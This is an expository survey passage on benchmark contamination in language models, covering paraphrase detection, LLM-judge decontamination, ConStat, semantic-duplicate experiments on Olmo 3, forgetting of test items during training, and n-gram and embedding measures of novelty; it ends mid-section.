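To test whether paraphrases that get past string filters matter, Yang and colleagues had GPT-4 reword the items of several benchmarks. For example, "Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs per day" in a GSM8K problem became "Janet's ducks produce 16 eggs each day". If a detector such as n-gram overlap still flagged the new version, GPT-4 reworded it again. They then trained models on the reworded items and tested them on the originals.

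| Model | Benchmark | Before, percent | After, percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | MMLU | 54.8 | 85.9 |
| Llama 2 13B | GSM8K | 28.7 | 95.3 |
| CodeLlama 13B | HumanEval | 36.0 | 81.1 |

GPT-4 scored 67.0 percent on HumanEval at the time. These gains are probably much larger than accidental contamination would produce, because the models were trained on a reworded copy of every test item, with 16 passes for MMLU. Still, they show that a training set can expose a model to a whole benchmark without triggering a string filter.

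Embeddings can help find matches between texts that are worded differently. A program can embed every test and training item and flag all pairs whose cosine similarity is above some threshold. Cosine similarity measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction, and it is 1 when the directions are the same. The filter in *Nemotron-CC-Math* (2025), for example, removes documents with a similarity above 0.9 to any benchmark question or answer.

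But no single similarity threshold works for every subject. Yang and colleagues found that abstract algebra questions resemble one another much more than sociology questions do. A threshold of 0.8 works for algebra but misses rewordings in sociology, while 0.4 produces many false positives in algebra. Detection can also fail on translations. An embedding model trained mainly on English found almost none of the MMLU questions that they had translated into Chinese, although a multilingual model found most of them.

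The LLM decontaminator uses embeddings only to make a shortlist. For each test item t, it finds the k training items with the highest cosine similarity to t. It then gives t and each of these items to a strong language model such as GPT-4, with a fixed prompt to judge whether the training item is a rewording of t. It outputs the pairs that the model judges to be rewordings. The shortlist reduces the number of pairs the model has to judge. HumanEval has 164 problems and CodeAlpaca, a training set written by an OpenAI model, has 20,000 items, which makes 3.3 million pairs. With k = 1, GPT-4 had to judge only 164 of them, and it found rewordings of 21 HumanEval problems. However, this setting misses any rewording that isn't the training item most similar to t.

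Yang and colleagues compared the detectors on 100 reworded pairs and 100 random pairs for each subject. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of duplicates found with the share of flagged pairs that are duplicates, and has a maximum of 1. On reworded English questions from MMLU, the decontaminator scored between 0.94 and 0.97, and 10-gram overlap scored 0. The 0 isn't very informative, because the rewording procedure discards versions that such a detector catches. The random pairs also make the judge's task easier than in practice, where all the pairs it receives are similar.

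Evidence from real training data supports the same conclusion, however. Spiesberger and colleagues found that no standard filter they tried removed more than 6.5 percent of the reworded or otherwise equivalent items in the training data of the model Olmo 3. Weerawardhena and colleagues ran four detectors on Tülu 3, a public collection of training data for chatbots. The table shows the percentage of test items each one flagged.

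| Benchmark | Exact match | 8-gram overlap | Embeddings | Embeddings and judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 46.3 |
| GSM8K | 0.0 | 0.2 | 83.0 | 4.4 |
| MATH | 0.0 | 0.3 | 52.6 | 5.3 |
| MMLU | 1.0 | 0.8 | 21.1 | 4.4 |

Depending on the detector, either none or all of HumanEval appears to be in Tülu 3. Many of the embedding matches share only a topic. For example, the question "How do you prevent SQL injection?" matched a request for a short article about checking user input. The last column is probably the most accurate, but its figures may be somewhat low because the judge checked only some of the matches.

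Models used as judges also make mistakes. Spiesberger and colleagues tested their judge, a Gemini model, on 190 pairs of programming problems they had labeled by hand. It recognized at least 96 percent of the pairs that state the same task and wrongly accepted at most 5.5 percent of the pairs that aren't duplicates. But among pairs from Codeforces, a programming contest site, it missed 30.4 percent of those in which the training problem was a more general version of the test problem.

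### Detection without the training data

All of these methods need access to the training data, which most developers don't release. Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024), in *ConStat*, work from test scores instead. They run the suspect model on the original benchmark and on a similar reference test. A lower score on the reference test could just mean that it is harder, so they also run about 20 other models on both tests. From these they fit a curve H, which matches scores by rank. If a score of 60 percent beats a certain share of the other models on the reference test, H(60) is the score that beats the same share on the original. The estimated contamination is

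δ = (score on the original) − H(score on the reference test).

In the worked example, a model scores 60 percent on the reference test, which corresponds to 37 percent on the original. It actually scores 72 percent on the original, so δ is 35 percentage points. Resampling the models and the test items shows how likely such a gap would be by chance.

Dekoninck and colleagues use three kinds of reference test to find out how far the model's advantage reaches:

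| Reference test | Name for an advantage that is lost there |
|---|---|
| The same items, reworded | Syntax-specific contamination |
| New items made in the same style | Sample-specific contamination |
| Another benchmark for the same ability | Benchmark-specific contamination |

A model that had memorized the text of the apple problem would lose its advantage on item 2, which rewords the problem. A model that had learned the answer, however the question was phrased, would keep its advantage on item 2 but lose it on item 3, where the numbers are new. Dekoninck and colleagues consider syntax-specific contamination the worst kind and benchmark-specific contamination by far the mildest.

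In tests on deliberately contaminated models, the method detected 89 percent of the syntax-specific cases and 98 percent of the sample-specific ones. Among 20 well-known models, it found no syntax-specific contamination but five sample-specific cases, including an advantage of about 8 points for Mistral-7b-v0.1 on GSM8K.

Benchmark-specific results are harder to interpret. Microsoft's Phi-2 had a 39-point advantage on GSM8K when the reference test was MathQA, another set of math problems. But MathQA requires an immediate choice among options, while GSM8K lets a model write out its reasoning, and Dekoninck and colleagues suspect that this difference explains much of the gap. ConStat also measures contamination only relative to the other models, so it can't detect contamination that they all share.

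It also defines contamination differently. A model that trained on every test item isn't contaminated if it does equally well on all the reference tests. But a model that never saw a test item can be, for instance if its developers picked it from thousands of candidates for its score on that benchmark.

### Same string, same meaning or same solution

Each method relies on an equivalence rule, which determines what differences to ignore when deciding whether two items are the same. N-gram filters approximate a rule of "same string". The LLM decontaminator checks for the same meaning. Spiesberger and colleagues use a broader rule of "same solution", under which a training item duplicates a test item if learning to solve the training item is enough to solve the test item. The table applies these rules to the apple problems, ignoring punctuation and capitals.

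| Item | What differs from the training problem | Same string | Same meaning | Same solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Duplicate | Duplicate | Duplicate |
| 1 | Punctuation | Duplicate | Duplicate | Duplicate |
| 2 | Wording | New | Duplicate | Duplicate |
| 3 | Numbers | New | New | Duplicate |
| 4 | Story and numbers | New | New | Duplicate |
| 5 | A second operation | New | New | New |
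| 6 | The meaning of "times" | New | New | New |

Item 5 is a borderline case under the solution rule, because the training problem covers the multiplication but not the subtraction. In their first prompt, Spiesberger and colleagues tell the judge not to count a training item that solves only part of the test item. In a second prompt, used for pairs the judge has already accepted, they ask only whether the training item supplies an important insight for a major part of the solution, a test that item 5 could pass.

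Like the literal test, the string rule wrongly counts item 2 as new. It also merges texts that have the same words but different uses, such as the question about vegetables.

The meaning rule handles item 2 correctly but separates problems that differ only in their numbers. Yang and colleagues found such a pair in GSM8K. In the test problem, Emil is 19, and when he turns 24 he will be half his father's age and twice his brother's. In the training problem, Diane is 16, and the same relations hold when she turns 30. In both problems, the answer is the sum of the other two people's present ages, which is 50 in Emil's case and 47 in Diane's. A model that had memorized the training problem could reuse its method on the test problem, but not its answer. Yang and colleagues leave open whether this is contamination. The meaning rule also treats a problem and its translation as the same, which is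 a mistake if the test is meant to show whether a model can read the second language.

The solution rule catches problems that differ only in their numbers, but it also treats all problems that need a single multiplication as the same problem. This greatly affects the results. Spiesberger and colleagues found and classified duplicates of Codeforces problems, of which 63 percent have a different problem statement and share only the algorithm, while 10 percent are ordinary paraphrases.

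In one of their pairs from MBPP, a set of beginners' programming problems, the test item asks for the greatest difference between the numbers of 0s and 1s in any stretch of a string of 0s and 1s. The training item asks for the greatest sum of any stretch of a list of numbers. Counting each 0 as +1 and each 1 as −1 turns the test item into the training item, so the pair is a duplicate under the solution rule. But nothing in the training item suggests this substitution, and thinking of it is most of the difficulty for somebody who already knows how to find the greatest sum.

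## What training on near-duplicates does to test scores

The solution rule assumes that a model that has learned to solve one problem can also solve its duplicates, however different they look. To check this, researchers can train a model on duplicates of some test items and see which scores rise. If only the scores on those items rise, the model has stored something specific to them. If scores on the rest of the test rise too, it has learned something more general. A control benchmark, which is a second test of the same ability, helps show how far the improvement extends beyond the original test.

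Spiesberger and colleagues ran this experiment in a study they revised in November 2026. They call items that are duplicates under the solution rule "semantic duplicates", and training on them "soft contamination". They call the resulting gain "shallow generalization" if it extends to unseen items in the same benchmark but not to related benchmarks.

### Duplicates in the training data of Olmo 3

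Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to continue trillions of words of general text. Post-training uses much smaller datasets. For the model Olmo 3, these contain about 2 million questions with answers to imitate (supervised finetuning), 260,000 pairs of better and worse answers, and 169,000 problems on which the model earns rewards for good answers (reinforcement learning). The Allen Institute for AI publishes all of this data, so outsiders can search it.

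Spiesberger and colleagues embedded all of the post-training data and 1 percent of the pretraining data, then gave their Gemini judge some of the most similar training items for each test item. They found semantic duplicates of about 76 percent of the Codeforces problems and of every MBPP problem. The MBPP result is less surprising given that its tasks include computing the volume of a sphere and reversing the vowels in a word, which programmers have written many times. The most similar training item was a duplicate for 90 percent of the MBPP problems but only 28 percent of the Codeforces problems, so a search that stopped at the closest match would have missed most of the Codeforces problems that had duplicates.

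These figures are probably too low. The search left out almost all of the pretraining data, and on the hand-labeled pairs the judge missed duplicates more often than it wrongly reported them. Its verdicts were fairly stable when it judged the same pairs ten times. Fleiss's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when all verdicts agree, was 0.78 for Codeforces and 0.90 for MBPP. Olmo 3's developers had filtered test items out of their data, but standard filters miss nearly all semantic duplicates.

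The search also found that at least 49.5 percent of ZebraLogic's 1,000 puzzles, in which the solver fills in a grid from clues, appear word for word in the reinforcement learning data. Olmo 3's reported score on ZebraLogic rose from 28.4 to 32.9 percent during that stage of training, and Spiesberger and colleagues think the copies are the likely reason. They found no duplicates of MuSR, a set of murder mysteries, which makes it the cleanest of their benchmarks for an experiment.

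### Training on duplicates of half a benchmark

Spiesberger and colleagues divided each benchmark into a seen half and an unseen half. They finetuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of the seen half only, then tested it on the original items of both halves and on a control benchmark. Recall of particular items may contribute to a gain on the seen half, but not to one on the unseen half unless the model had encountered those items before the experiment. The difference between the two gains therefore roughly measures how much knowing the particular items adds.

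Each of the 250 MuSR mysteries is a long story about two suspects, generated from a tree of facts about means, motive and opportunity. Using these trees makes it easy to produce duplicates that differ from the original by varying amounts. The researchers had a language model write new stories from the same tree, from a tree with one branch changed, or from a tree with all the branches about the innocent suspect changed, always keeping the same culprit. The control is True Detective, another collection of mysteries. The table shows accuracy in percent.

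| Training items | MuSR, seen half | MuSR, unseen half | True Detective |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| Exact copies | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| New story, same facts | 85.8 | 86.2 | 29.3 |
| New story, one branch changed | 85.7 | 86.0 | 28.3 |
| New story, all such branches changed | 87.5 | 87.9 | 29.8 |
| Similar items from finetuning data | – | 68.6 | 25.1 |
| Similar items from reinforcement learning data | – | 65.3 | 26.7 |

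Training on duplicates raised accuracy on the unseen half by 20 to 22 points. Accuracy on the two halves never differed by more than a point, even after training on exact copies, so knowing the particular mysteries added nothing measurable. The model learned how to solve mysteries of this kind. Some of the gain came from the reasoning that a stronger model had written for the training items. In a shorter run, Olmo 3 reached 86 to 87 percent when it imitated Claude Opus 4.5 and 81 to 83 percent when it imitated GPT-4.1 mini.

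The flat scores on True Detective are only weak evidence of shallow generalization. Olmo 3 scores close to chance there, and when a test is too hard for a model, its scores can stay flat even if its deductions have improved. Scores on six easier tests of science, reading and common sense also moved by less than 2 points, but those tests have little to do with solving mysteries.

On MBPP, the duplicates were alternative Python solutions to the same tasks, and the control was HumanEval.

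| Training items | MBPP, seen half | MBPP, unseen half | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| Exact copies | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| Semantic duplicates | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |
| Similar items from finetuning data | – | 48.8 | 53.1 |

Training on exact copies mostly produced recall here, raising scores by 16.6 points on the seen half and 2.4 points on the unseen half. Training on semantic duplicates raised scores by 8.7 and 7.2 points, respectively. Each score has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the gain on the unseen half would not be convincing without the other benchmarks.

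The 11.7-point rise on HumanEval doesn't fit the pattern. Shallow generalization would have left HumanEval flat, but its score rose more than the score on either half of MBPP. One possible reason is how the researchers made these duplicates. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote several solutions to each task, with instructions to make each one different and to put a comment above every line explaining what it does. Such solutions are decent teaching material for Python in general. Training on duplicates can therefore improve an ability well beyond the benchmark, at least when the duplicates are varied and the control is close to the original test.

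ZebraLogic is an exception in the other direction. The researchers made its duplicates by shuffling the clues, substituting categories (such as shapes for colors) and paraphrasing. The control was ARC-Challenge, a school science test.

| Training items | ZebraLogic, seen half | ZebraLogic, unseen half | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 36.9 | 50.1 |
| Exact copies | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
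| Paraphrased | 39.2 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
| Shuffled and substituted | 36.0 | 36.8 | 50.7 |
| Shuffled and paraphrased | 38.0 | 36.0 | 49.4 |
| Shuffled, substituted and paraphrased | 28.0 | 28.4 | 50.4 |
| Similar items from finetuning data | – | 22.9 | – |

Exact copies improved scores on both halves, but semantic duplicates hardly helped, and the most heavily altered ones lowered the model's score by more than 8 points. Spiesberger and colleagues tentatively suggest that the three changes together moved the puzzles and the accompanying reasoning too far from the original format. Alternatively, any further finetuning may have overwritten some of what the model had gained in reinforcement learning. Finetuning on merely similar items lowered its score to 22.9 percent, closer to the 18 percent Olmo 3 scored after its original supervised finetuning. The results are hard to interpret because the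 model had already trained on copies of many of the "unseen" puzzles. ARC-Challenge is also an odd control, since a model could become much better at logic puzzles without knowing any more science.

### Why merely similar items didn't help

The last rows of the tables test whether scores rose because the training items were on the same topic as the test items, rather than because they were duplicates. The researchers also finetuned Olmo 3 on the items in its own training data that had the highest cosine similarity to the test items without being duplicates. Accuracy changed by less than 3 points on MuSR and MBPP, and it fell on ZebraLogic.

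The likely reason is that many of these items share only a subject with the test items, as many of the embedding matches in Tülu 3 did. A story can be about a murder without requiring the reader to compare two suspects' means, motives and opportunities. In the researchers' search for duplicates, fewer than 1 percent of pairs with a cosine similarity below about 0.35 were duplicates. Among pairs above 0.8, 60 to 85 percent were, so a good number of very similar pairs still had different solutions.

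But this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of duplication. On MuSR, the unseen half improved just as much as the seen half, although for the unseen half the training items were only other mysteries of the same kind, with the same format and well-written reasoning. A more informative comparison would train one model on duplicates of test mysteries and another on the same number of entirely new mysteries from the same generator. If both improved equally, the gains would come from practice on that kind of problem, whether or not any training item duplicated a test item.

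### Four duplicates in 10,000 examples

Training on nothing but duplicates is unrealistic, so Spiesberger and colleagues also estimated how common they are in real data. Among the 0.1 percent of training items most similar to an MBPP problem, about 40 percent were duplicates, which gives

0.001 × 0.4 = 0.0004,

or 4 duplicates of a given test item per 10,000 training examples. They consider this conservative. It is still a rough figure. Summed over the 257 problems in MBPP's test set, it would make about a tenth of all training examples duplicates of some MBPP problem, unless many of them duplicate several problems at once.

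They then applied this rate to MuSR. One training set had 10,000 ordinary finetuning examples. In another, they replaced 500 of these with four semantic duplicates of each of the 125 seen mysteries. In a third, they replaced 500 with four exact copies of each mystery. They finetuned three models on each set for ten passes and sampled 20 answers per question. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Model | Half of MuSR | Before | Ordinary data only | With semantic duplicates | With exact copies |
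|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | Seen | 49.9 | 52.5 | 69.4 | 75.5 |
| Olmo-3-7B | Unseen | 49.8 | 51.0 | 62.4 | 51.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | Seen | 55.4 | 60.4 | 73.6 | 99.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | Unseen | 51.2 | 59.0 | 68.9 | 65.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Seen | 55.5 | 62.3 | 77.6 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Unseen | 55.1 | 63.3 | 74.7 | 75.0 |

Compared with ordinary data, semantic duplicates raised accuracy on the unseen half by a statistically significant 10 to 11 points in all three models. The gain on the seen half was only 3 to 6 points larger. With exact copies, it was 23 to 32 points larger because the models could recall those mysteries. Qwen3.5-9B's results on the unseen half alone aren't enough to tell which kind of duplicate it had trained on.

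For Olmo, the effect appeared late. After five passes, the models trained with and without semantic duplicates scored equally well on the unseen half. A gap opened later, partly because accuracy with ordinary data fell from 57.4 to 51.0 percent. Scores on True Detective stayed flat for Olmo but rose modestly for Qwen3-8B, which again does not quite fit the shallow pattern.

Guessing between two suspects gives the right answer half the time, so all three models started at or near chance. They were base models, which have had pretraining but no post-training, so some of the gain may come from learning what the task requires rather than from reasoning better. Duplicates of each mystery made up 4 in 10,000 training examples, but duplicates of all 125 mysteries together made up 5 percent, and each model went through them ten times. The experiment shows how much a benchmark score could rise if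 duplicates of its items were as common as those of MBPP problems seem to be. It doesn't show that any published MuSR score is inflated, since Olmo 3's data contain no natural duplicates of MuSR.

These results all come from open models of modest size. The earlier experiments also used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. Full finetuning might have produced larger or smaller effects. The leading models have far more parameters and much more training data, including synthetic rewordings that developers produce on purpose. Duplicates are probably more common in that data, but outsiders can't search it.

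### How models forget exact copies

A test item in the training data doesn't necessarily affect the finished model. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) inserted questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks into the pretraining data of small models, between 4 and 144 times each, and held back 10,000 other questions for comparison. They measured training length in multiples of the "Chinchilla" amount, the roughly 20 tokens per parameter that an influential 2022 study recommended. Developers now usually train for much longer.

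At exactly the Chinchilla amount, a model with 1.6 billion parameters correctly answered 52 percent of the held-back questions, 68 percent of the questions it had seen 4 times, and 95 percent of the questions it had seen 144 times. In another experiment, the researchers inserted the questions early in the training of a much smaller model, between one and two times the Chinchilla amount, and then continued with fresh text. By seven times the Chinchilla amount, the advantage had disappeared, even for questions with 144 copies. They also inserted four benchmarks into the training data of OLMo-7B, four times each. This raised its average score by 17 points, but 87 percent of that gain disappeared after 13 percent of the remaining training.

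Part of the explanation is weight decay, a common setting that shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step. If γ is the size of the step and λ the strength of the decay, the direct contribution of an earlier update shrinks over T steps by the factor

w = (1 − γ₁λ)(1 − γ₂λ) … (1 − γ_Tλ).

With γ = 0.0003 and λ = 0.1, for example, about 5 percent is left after 100,000 steps. In experiments by Bordt and colleagues, forgetting was faster than this factor predicts, and it also occurred, somewhat more slowly, without weight decay. They estimate from the factor that Llama 3 405B has probably forgotten the first tenth of its training data, but this is an extrapolation, because the largest model on which they measured forgetting has 7 billion parameters.

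Forgetting also depends on fresh data. When the small model kept cycling through the same 100 million tokens, its advantage on the contaminated questions leveled off above zero. Copies spread throughout training are harder to forget than copies that come early. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) distributed copies evenly through a run of 210 billion tokens, about seven times the Chinchilla amount for their model. At the end of the run, the model had an advantage of about one percentage point on questions that appeared 4 times and 19 points on questions that appeared 144 times.

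*The Contamination Paradox* attributes the difference between the large and negligible effects to dose. How much of a test set a model memorizes depends on its parameter count and on how much memorizing the test set would reduce its training loss. That reduction depends on the test set's share of the training data. One copy of 10,000 benchmark questions made up about 0.003 percent of the training data for one of Bordt and colleagues' models, while duplicates made up 5 percent of the examples in the MuSR run.

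Training on test items may give a model an advantage that disappears from its scores with further pretraining but returns after post-training. Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, put five copies of the GSM8K and MBPP test sets into the first 2 billion of 25 billion tokens of additional pretraining. By the end, the contaminated models scored about the same as clean ones. The researchers then post-trained both on the benchmarks' official training sets, which contain no test items, and the contaminated models moved ahead by 2 to 4 points in nearly every case. After supervised finetuning, they led only on the contaminated benchmarks. After reinforcement learning, they also had a smaller lead on HumanEval and on GSMPlus, which consists of edited GSM8K problems. These differences are small. For two models that each solve about half of GSM8K's 1,319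 test problems, the 95 percent margin of error on the difference is nearly 4 points. The evidence is mainly that the pattern repeats across models, none of which has more than 4 billion parameters.

Forgetting is therefore only partly reassuring about semantic duplicates. Bordt and colleagues tested only exact copies in pretraining. Many of the duplicates in Olmo 3's data are in the post-training collections, which are not followed by a long stretch of fresh text. The gains are also of a different kind. One of Bordt and colleagues' models scored over 97 percent on the questions it had trained on, but this gain did not carry over to other questions. It answered 42.2 percent of the held-back questions correctly, compared with 41.9 percent for a clean model.

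In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) found equally narrow recall in models with 34 to 344 million parameters trained on copies of MATH, a set of competition problems. With many copies in the training data, scores approached 100 percent. When they reworded the problems or changed the numbers, the models solved almost none of them, just like models that had never seen the test. Larger models that learn from written-out reasoning evidently learn more from a training problem than its text, as the MuSR results show.

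### Practice on the same kind of task

Scores on the unseen half of a benchmark can rise even if no training item duplicates any test item. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) use "training on the test task" for any way developers let knowledge of a test shape training, such as adding multiple-choice questions to the pretraining data or choosing data mixtures by their effect on benchmark scores. They don't consider this cheating, and compare it to training at altitude for the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which is 2,340 meters above sea level. Such training gave runners an advantage, and the organizers never banned it.

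They examined 56 base models and asked whether those trained after November 2023 did better than older ones for the same amount of computation. For this they fitted the equation

A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r,

where A is accuracy, C the computation used in pretraining, c the point at which scores begin to rise above chance, and r the accuracy of guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average lead. It was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

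The researchers then finetuned every model on the same data for each test, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and 600,000 math problems for GSM8K. Afterward, the newer models' lead was half a point on both tests and no longer statistically significant. The older models had trailed mostly because they had been trained on less material of this kind.

The newer models' lead is unlikely to have come from memorized test items, because it depended on the format of the questions. ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, a test of common sense, are usually scored by checking which answer has the highest probability as a continuation of the question. Newer models had almost no lead on either test when scored this way. When the researchers presented the same questions in MMLU's format, with lettered options to choose from, newer models led by 12 points on ARC-Challenge and 11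 on HellaSwag. Switching MMLU to the continuation format reduced their lead there from 7 points to less than one. Memorized answers should have helped in both formats, so the newer models seem to have been better at multiple-choice questions rather than more knowledgeable.

This kind of practice is hard to distinguish from soft contamination. The solution rule is so broad that a large enough set of practice problems will contain duplicates of most items in a simple test. The MuSR results fit practice at least as well as contamination, because scores on the unseen half improved nearly as much as scores on the seen half.

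### What a high score on near-duplicates justifies

A model that solves near-duplicates such as items 3 and 4 of the apple problems has a method it can apply to other problems of the same kind. This is more than recall, and may be called local generalization. It gives us reason to expect that the model will also solve a problem about 9 boxes of 6 pencils, but no basis for predicting whether it will solve item 5, which needs a second operation.

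The same caution applies to comparisons between models. On MuSR, a model trained on 10,000 examples that included 500 duplicates scored 10 points higher than an otherwise identical model on mysteries that neither had seen. A 10-point lead on a benchmark may therefore hold for tasks that resemble the benchmark and disappear on others. A lead on similar tasks may be all a user needs, and Spiesberger and colleagues concede that local generalization may suffice in practice if developers include all common tasks in the training data. They also warn against reading their study as a debunking of language models, since it shows that some of the gains are shallow, not that they are illusory.

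## Measuring how far one input lies from the training data

Whether a gain carries over to another task depends on how closely that task resembles the training data, which a yes-or-no check for duplicates can't measure. Under the meaning rule, items 3 and 6 of the apple problems both count as new, although item 3 changes only the numbers and item 6 changes what "times" means. A graded measure instead scores each item by its distance from the training data. Researchers have built such measures from word sequences, embeddings, probabilities and the activity inside a model, and the results often conflict.

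### The share of unseen word sequences

The easiest measure to compute is the share of a text's n-grams that don't occur in the reference corpus:

novelty = (n-grams in the text that don't occur in the corpus) / (n-grams in the text).

Suppose the apple training problem is the whole corpus, and ignore capitals and punctuation. Item 3 ("Ann has 7 bags with 6 apples each. How many apples?") has ten 2-grams. The four that contain a 7 or a 6 are new, so its novelty is 0.40. Item 2, the paraphrase, shares only "3 bags" and "4 apples" with the training problem. Twelve of its 14 2-grams are new, so its novelty is 0.86. The paraphrase scores as more novel than the problem with a different answer, as it does with Jaccard similarity.

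Scrambling the words of the training problem into nonsense gives an even higher score. "Bags how 4 Ann each has with apples many 3 apples?" uses exactly the same words, but none of its 2-grams occurs in the training problem, so its novelty is 1, the maximum.

To deal with this, Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Memorization*, combine originality o, the share of unseen n-grams, with a quality score q between 0 and 1. They define novelty as the harmonic mean of the two,

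novelty = 2oq / (o + q),

which stays close to the smaller number. An output with o = 0.9 and q = 0.1 gets 0.18, while one with 0.5 for both gets 0.5.

In one study, OLMo and Pythia models finished stories, wrote lines of poetry and solved practical problems with everyday objects. The researchers counted n-grams of four to six words that were absent from the training data, and GPT-4o graded the quality of the outputs. When they raised the temperature of OLMo-7B from 0.5 to 2, the share of unseen n-grams kept rising, but the combined score for novelty and quality rose at first and then fell as the text got worse. *Evaluating LLM Creativity through Long-Tail Performance* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same trade-off. Doubling the temperature raised the average novelty of four models' outputs from 0.447 to 0.610 and cut their average quality from 0.506 to 0.222.

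An original but poor output (o = 0.9, q = 0.3) and a good but familiar one (o = 0.3, q = 0.9) get the same combined score, 0.45. The score also depends on the grader, and GPT-4o's grades correlated only moderately with human ones (0.53 to 0.62, depending on the task).

The same text can score as more or less novel depending on the reference corpus. When Padmakumar and colleagues scored the human-written solutions to the practical problems, 75 percent of the solutions' 5-grams were missing from the Pile, but only 60 percent were missing from Dolma, which is several times larger.

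Studies disagree about whether instruction tuning, the part of post-training that teaches a model to follow requests, makes models less original. *AI as Humanity's Salieri* (2024) measures creativity by how much of a text a program can piece together from snippets found on the web. Padmakumar and colleagues report that the paper found models less original after training on human preferences. In their own comparison of OLMo-7B with its tuned version, which used the models' training data as the reference corpus, the tuned version was more original on all three tasks. They suggest that the difference in reference corpus could explain the disagreement, but the two studies also used different models, so this remains a guess.

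### Distance to the nearest training text

Davydov and colleagues use embeddings instead of n-grams. They define the novelty of an output y as its distance from the most similar document d in the training corpus C:

novelty(y) = min over d in C of (1 − cos(φ(y), φ(d))).

Here φ turns a text into an embedding. The cosine similarity of two embeddings u and v is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, u · v / (|u| |v|).

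A list of word counts is a very crude embedding, but it is easy to work with. The training problem about Ann contains nine words once and "apples" twice, so its embedding has length √(9 + 4) = √13. The embedding of item 3 has the same length. The two problems share seven of the words that occur once, and both use "apples" twice, so the dot product of their embeddings is 7 + 4 = 11. Their cosine similarity is 11/13, or 0.85, and the distance is 0.15.

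The measure depends only on the nearest document, so it doesn't reflect how common an item is in the corpus. Adding one copy of item 3 would reduce its distance to 0, and adding ten thousand more would leave it there.

Davydov and colleagues applied their definition to SmolLM and SmolLM2, two families of small language models with public training data, in three steps:

1. **Retrieval.** They divided the training data into chunks of 512 tokens and embedded them all, which took about 8,000 hours on a powerful graphics processor. For each generated text, a program fetches the 100 chunks with the most similar embeddings.
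2. **Reranking.** The program cuts the generated text into pieces of 50 to 500 tokens. A slower model, which compares texts token by token, scores each piece against the 100 chunks, and the program keeps the highest score. Chunks that ranked near the bottom of the 100 rarely came out on top, so fetching more would have made little difference.
3. **Calibration.** The program divides each score by the median score of human-written text of the same kind and length that isn't in the training data.

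Calibration is necessary because even human text that is certainly absent from the corpus gets similarity scores above zero, and these scores vary with length and subject. If a piece scores 24 and the human median is 20, for example, its calibrated score is 1.2, so it is closer to the training data than typical human text. A calibrated score below 1 indicates that a piece is more novel than typical human text.

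When SmolLM continued human documents, its calibrated scores were close to 1. Without a document to continue, both SmolLM and SmolLM2 produced text closer to their training data. Instruction-tuned models generally produced more novel text than base models, and small SmolLM2 models produced more novel text than large ones.

Correct answers to GSM8K's math problems were closer to the training data than those to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. This is probably because there are few ways to write out a short calculation. But Davydov and colleagues left out wrong answers, so they compared the models on different sets of questions. The smaller SmolLM2 base model contributed 40 correct GSM8K answers and the larger one 394, and the 40 were presumably for easier problems.

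Davydov and colleagues consider the scores robust to differences in style, but one of their examples casts doubt on this. Two versions of a SmolLM2 model solved a problem about a slow car with the same two calculations, 60/2 = 30 and 480/30 = 16, in nearly the same words. One answer scored 1.31 and the other 0.73, so one counts as less novel than human text and the other as more novel. Scores for single short answers are evidently noisy, and they recommend the method only for comparing sets of outputs.

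Even those comparisons depend on the human baseline. Calibrating the TruthfulQA scores with a different set of approved answers made two instruction-tuned models swap ranks, although the main trends held. In a blind test on 149 pairs of answers, one human reader's choice of the more novel or creative answer matched the scores 83 percent of the time.

### Scoring the question instead of the answer

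All of these methods score a model's output. To measure how far a test question lies from the training data, one can replace y with the question x in the formula. One can then compute the score before any model answers, and it is the same for every model trained on that data. This score doesn't require filtering for correct answers, but someone still has to check that the question makes sense. The calibration texts also have to be human questions that aren't in the corpus, instead of human answers.

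Two questions can be close but have different answers, as with item 5 of the apple problems and the training problem. A question can also be far from every training question even though a textbook in the training data explains the method for answering it.

Wang and colleagues score both sides. They start from the probability of a question and answer together in some chosen source of text,

P_ref(x, y) = P_ref(x) · P_ref(y | x),

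and call the region where this is low the long tail. A pair can be in the tail because the question is unusual, because the answer is unusual for that question, or both. In practice they don't estimate these probabilities. They use the share of 4-grams that are missing from the Pile, first for the question and then for the answers of 26 models, averaged. The item's score is the geometric mean of the two, so a question with 0.81 and answers with 0.25 would get √(0.81 × 0.25) = 0.45.

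They chose the Pile because it predates all 15 of their benchmarks. However, it isn't the training data of most of the models they tested, so a question far from the Pile may still resemble the data those models were trained on. The score also depends on which models they tested, because it is based partly on those models' answers.

Novelty in this sense differs from difficulty. Wang and colleagues selected the hardest and the most novel of 1,000 problems in MATH. Only 7 percent of the selections overlapped, compared with 17 percent for a random selection. The novel problems were somewhat easier than average, with a mean difficulty of 2.38 on a scale from 1 to 5. In a set of English reading tests, the overlap was 23 percent, about twice that of a random selection, so novelty and difficulty were somewhat related there.

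### Probability under a corpus or a model

Probability takes into account how common something is, which the distance to the nearest text does not. One can estimate it directly from a corpus. For each word, the method in *Death of the Novel(ty)* finds the longest run of preceding words that occurs in the corpus and computes

P(word | preceding words) = (occurrences of the run followed by the word) / (occurrences of the run).

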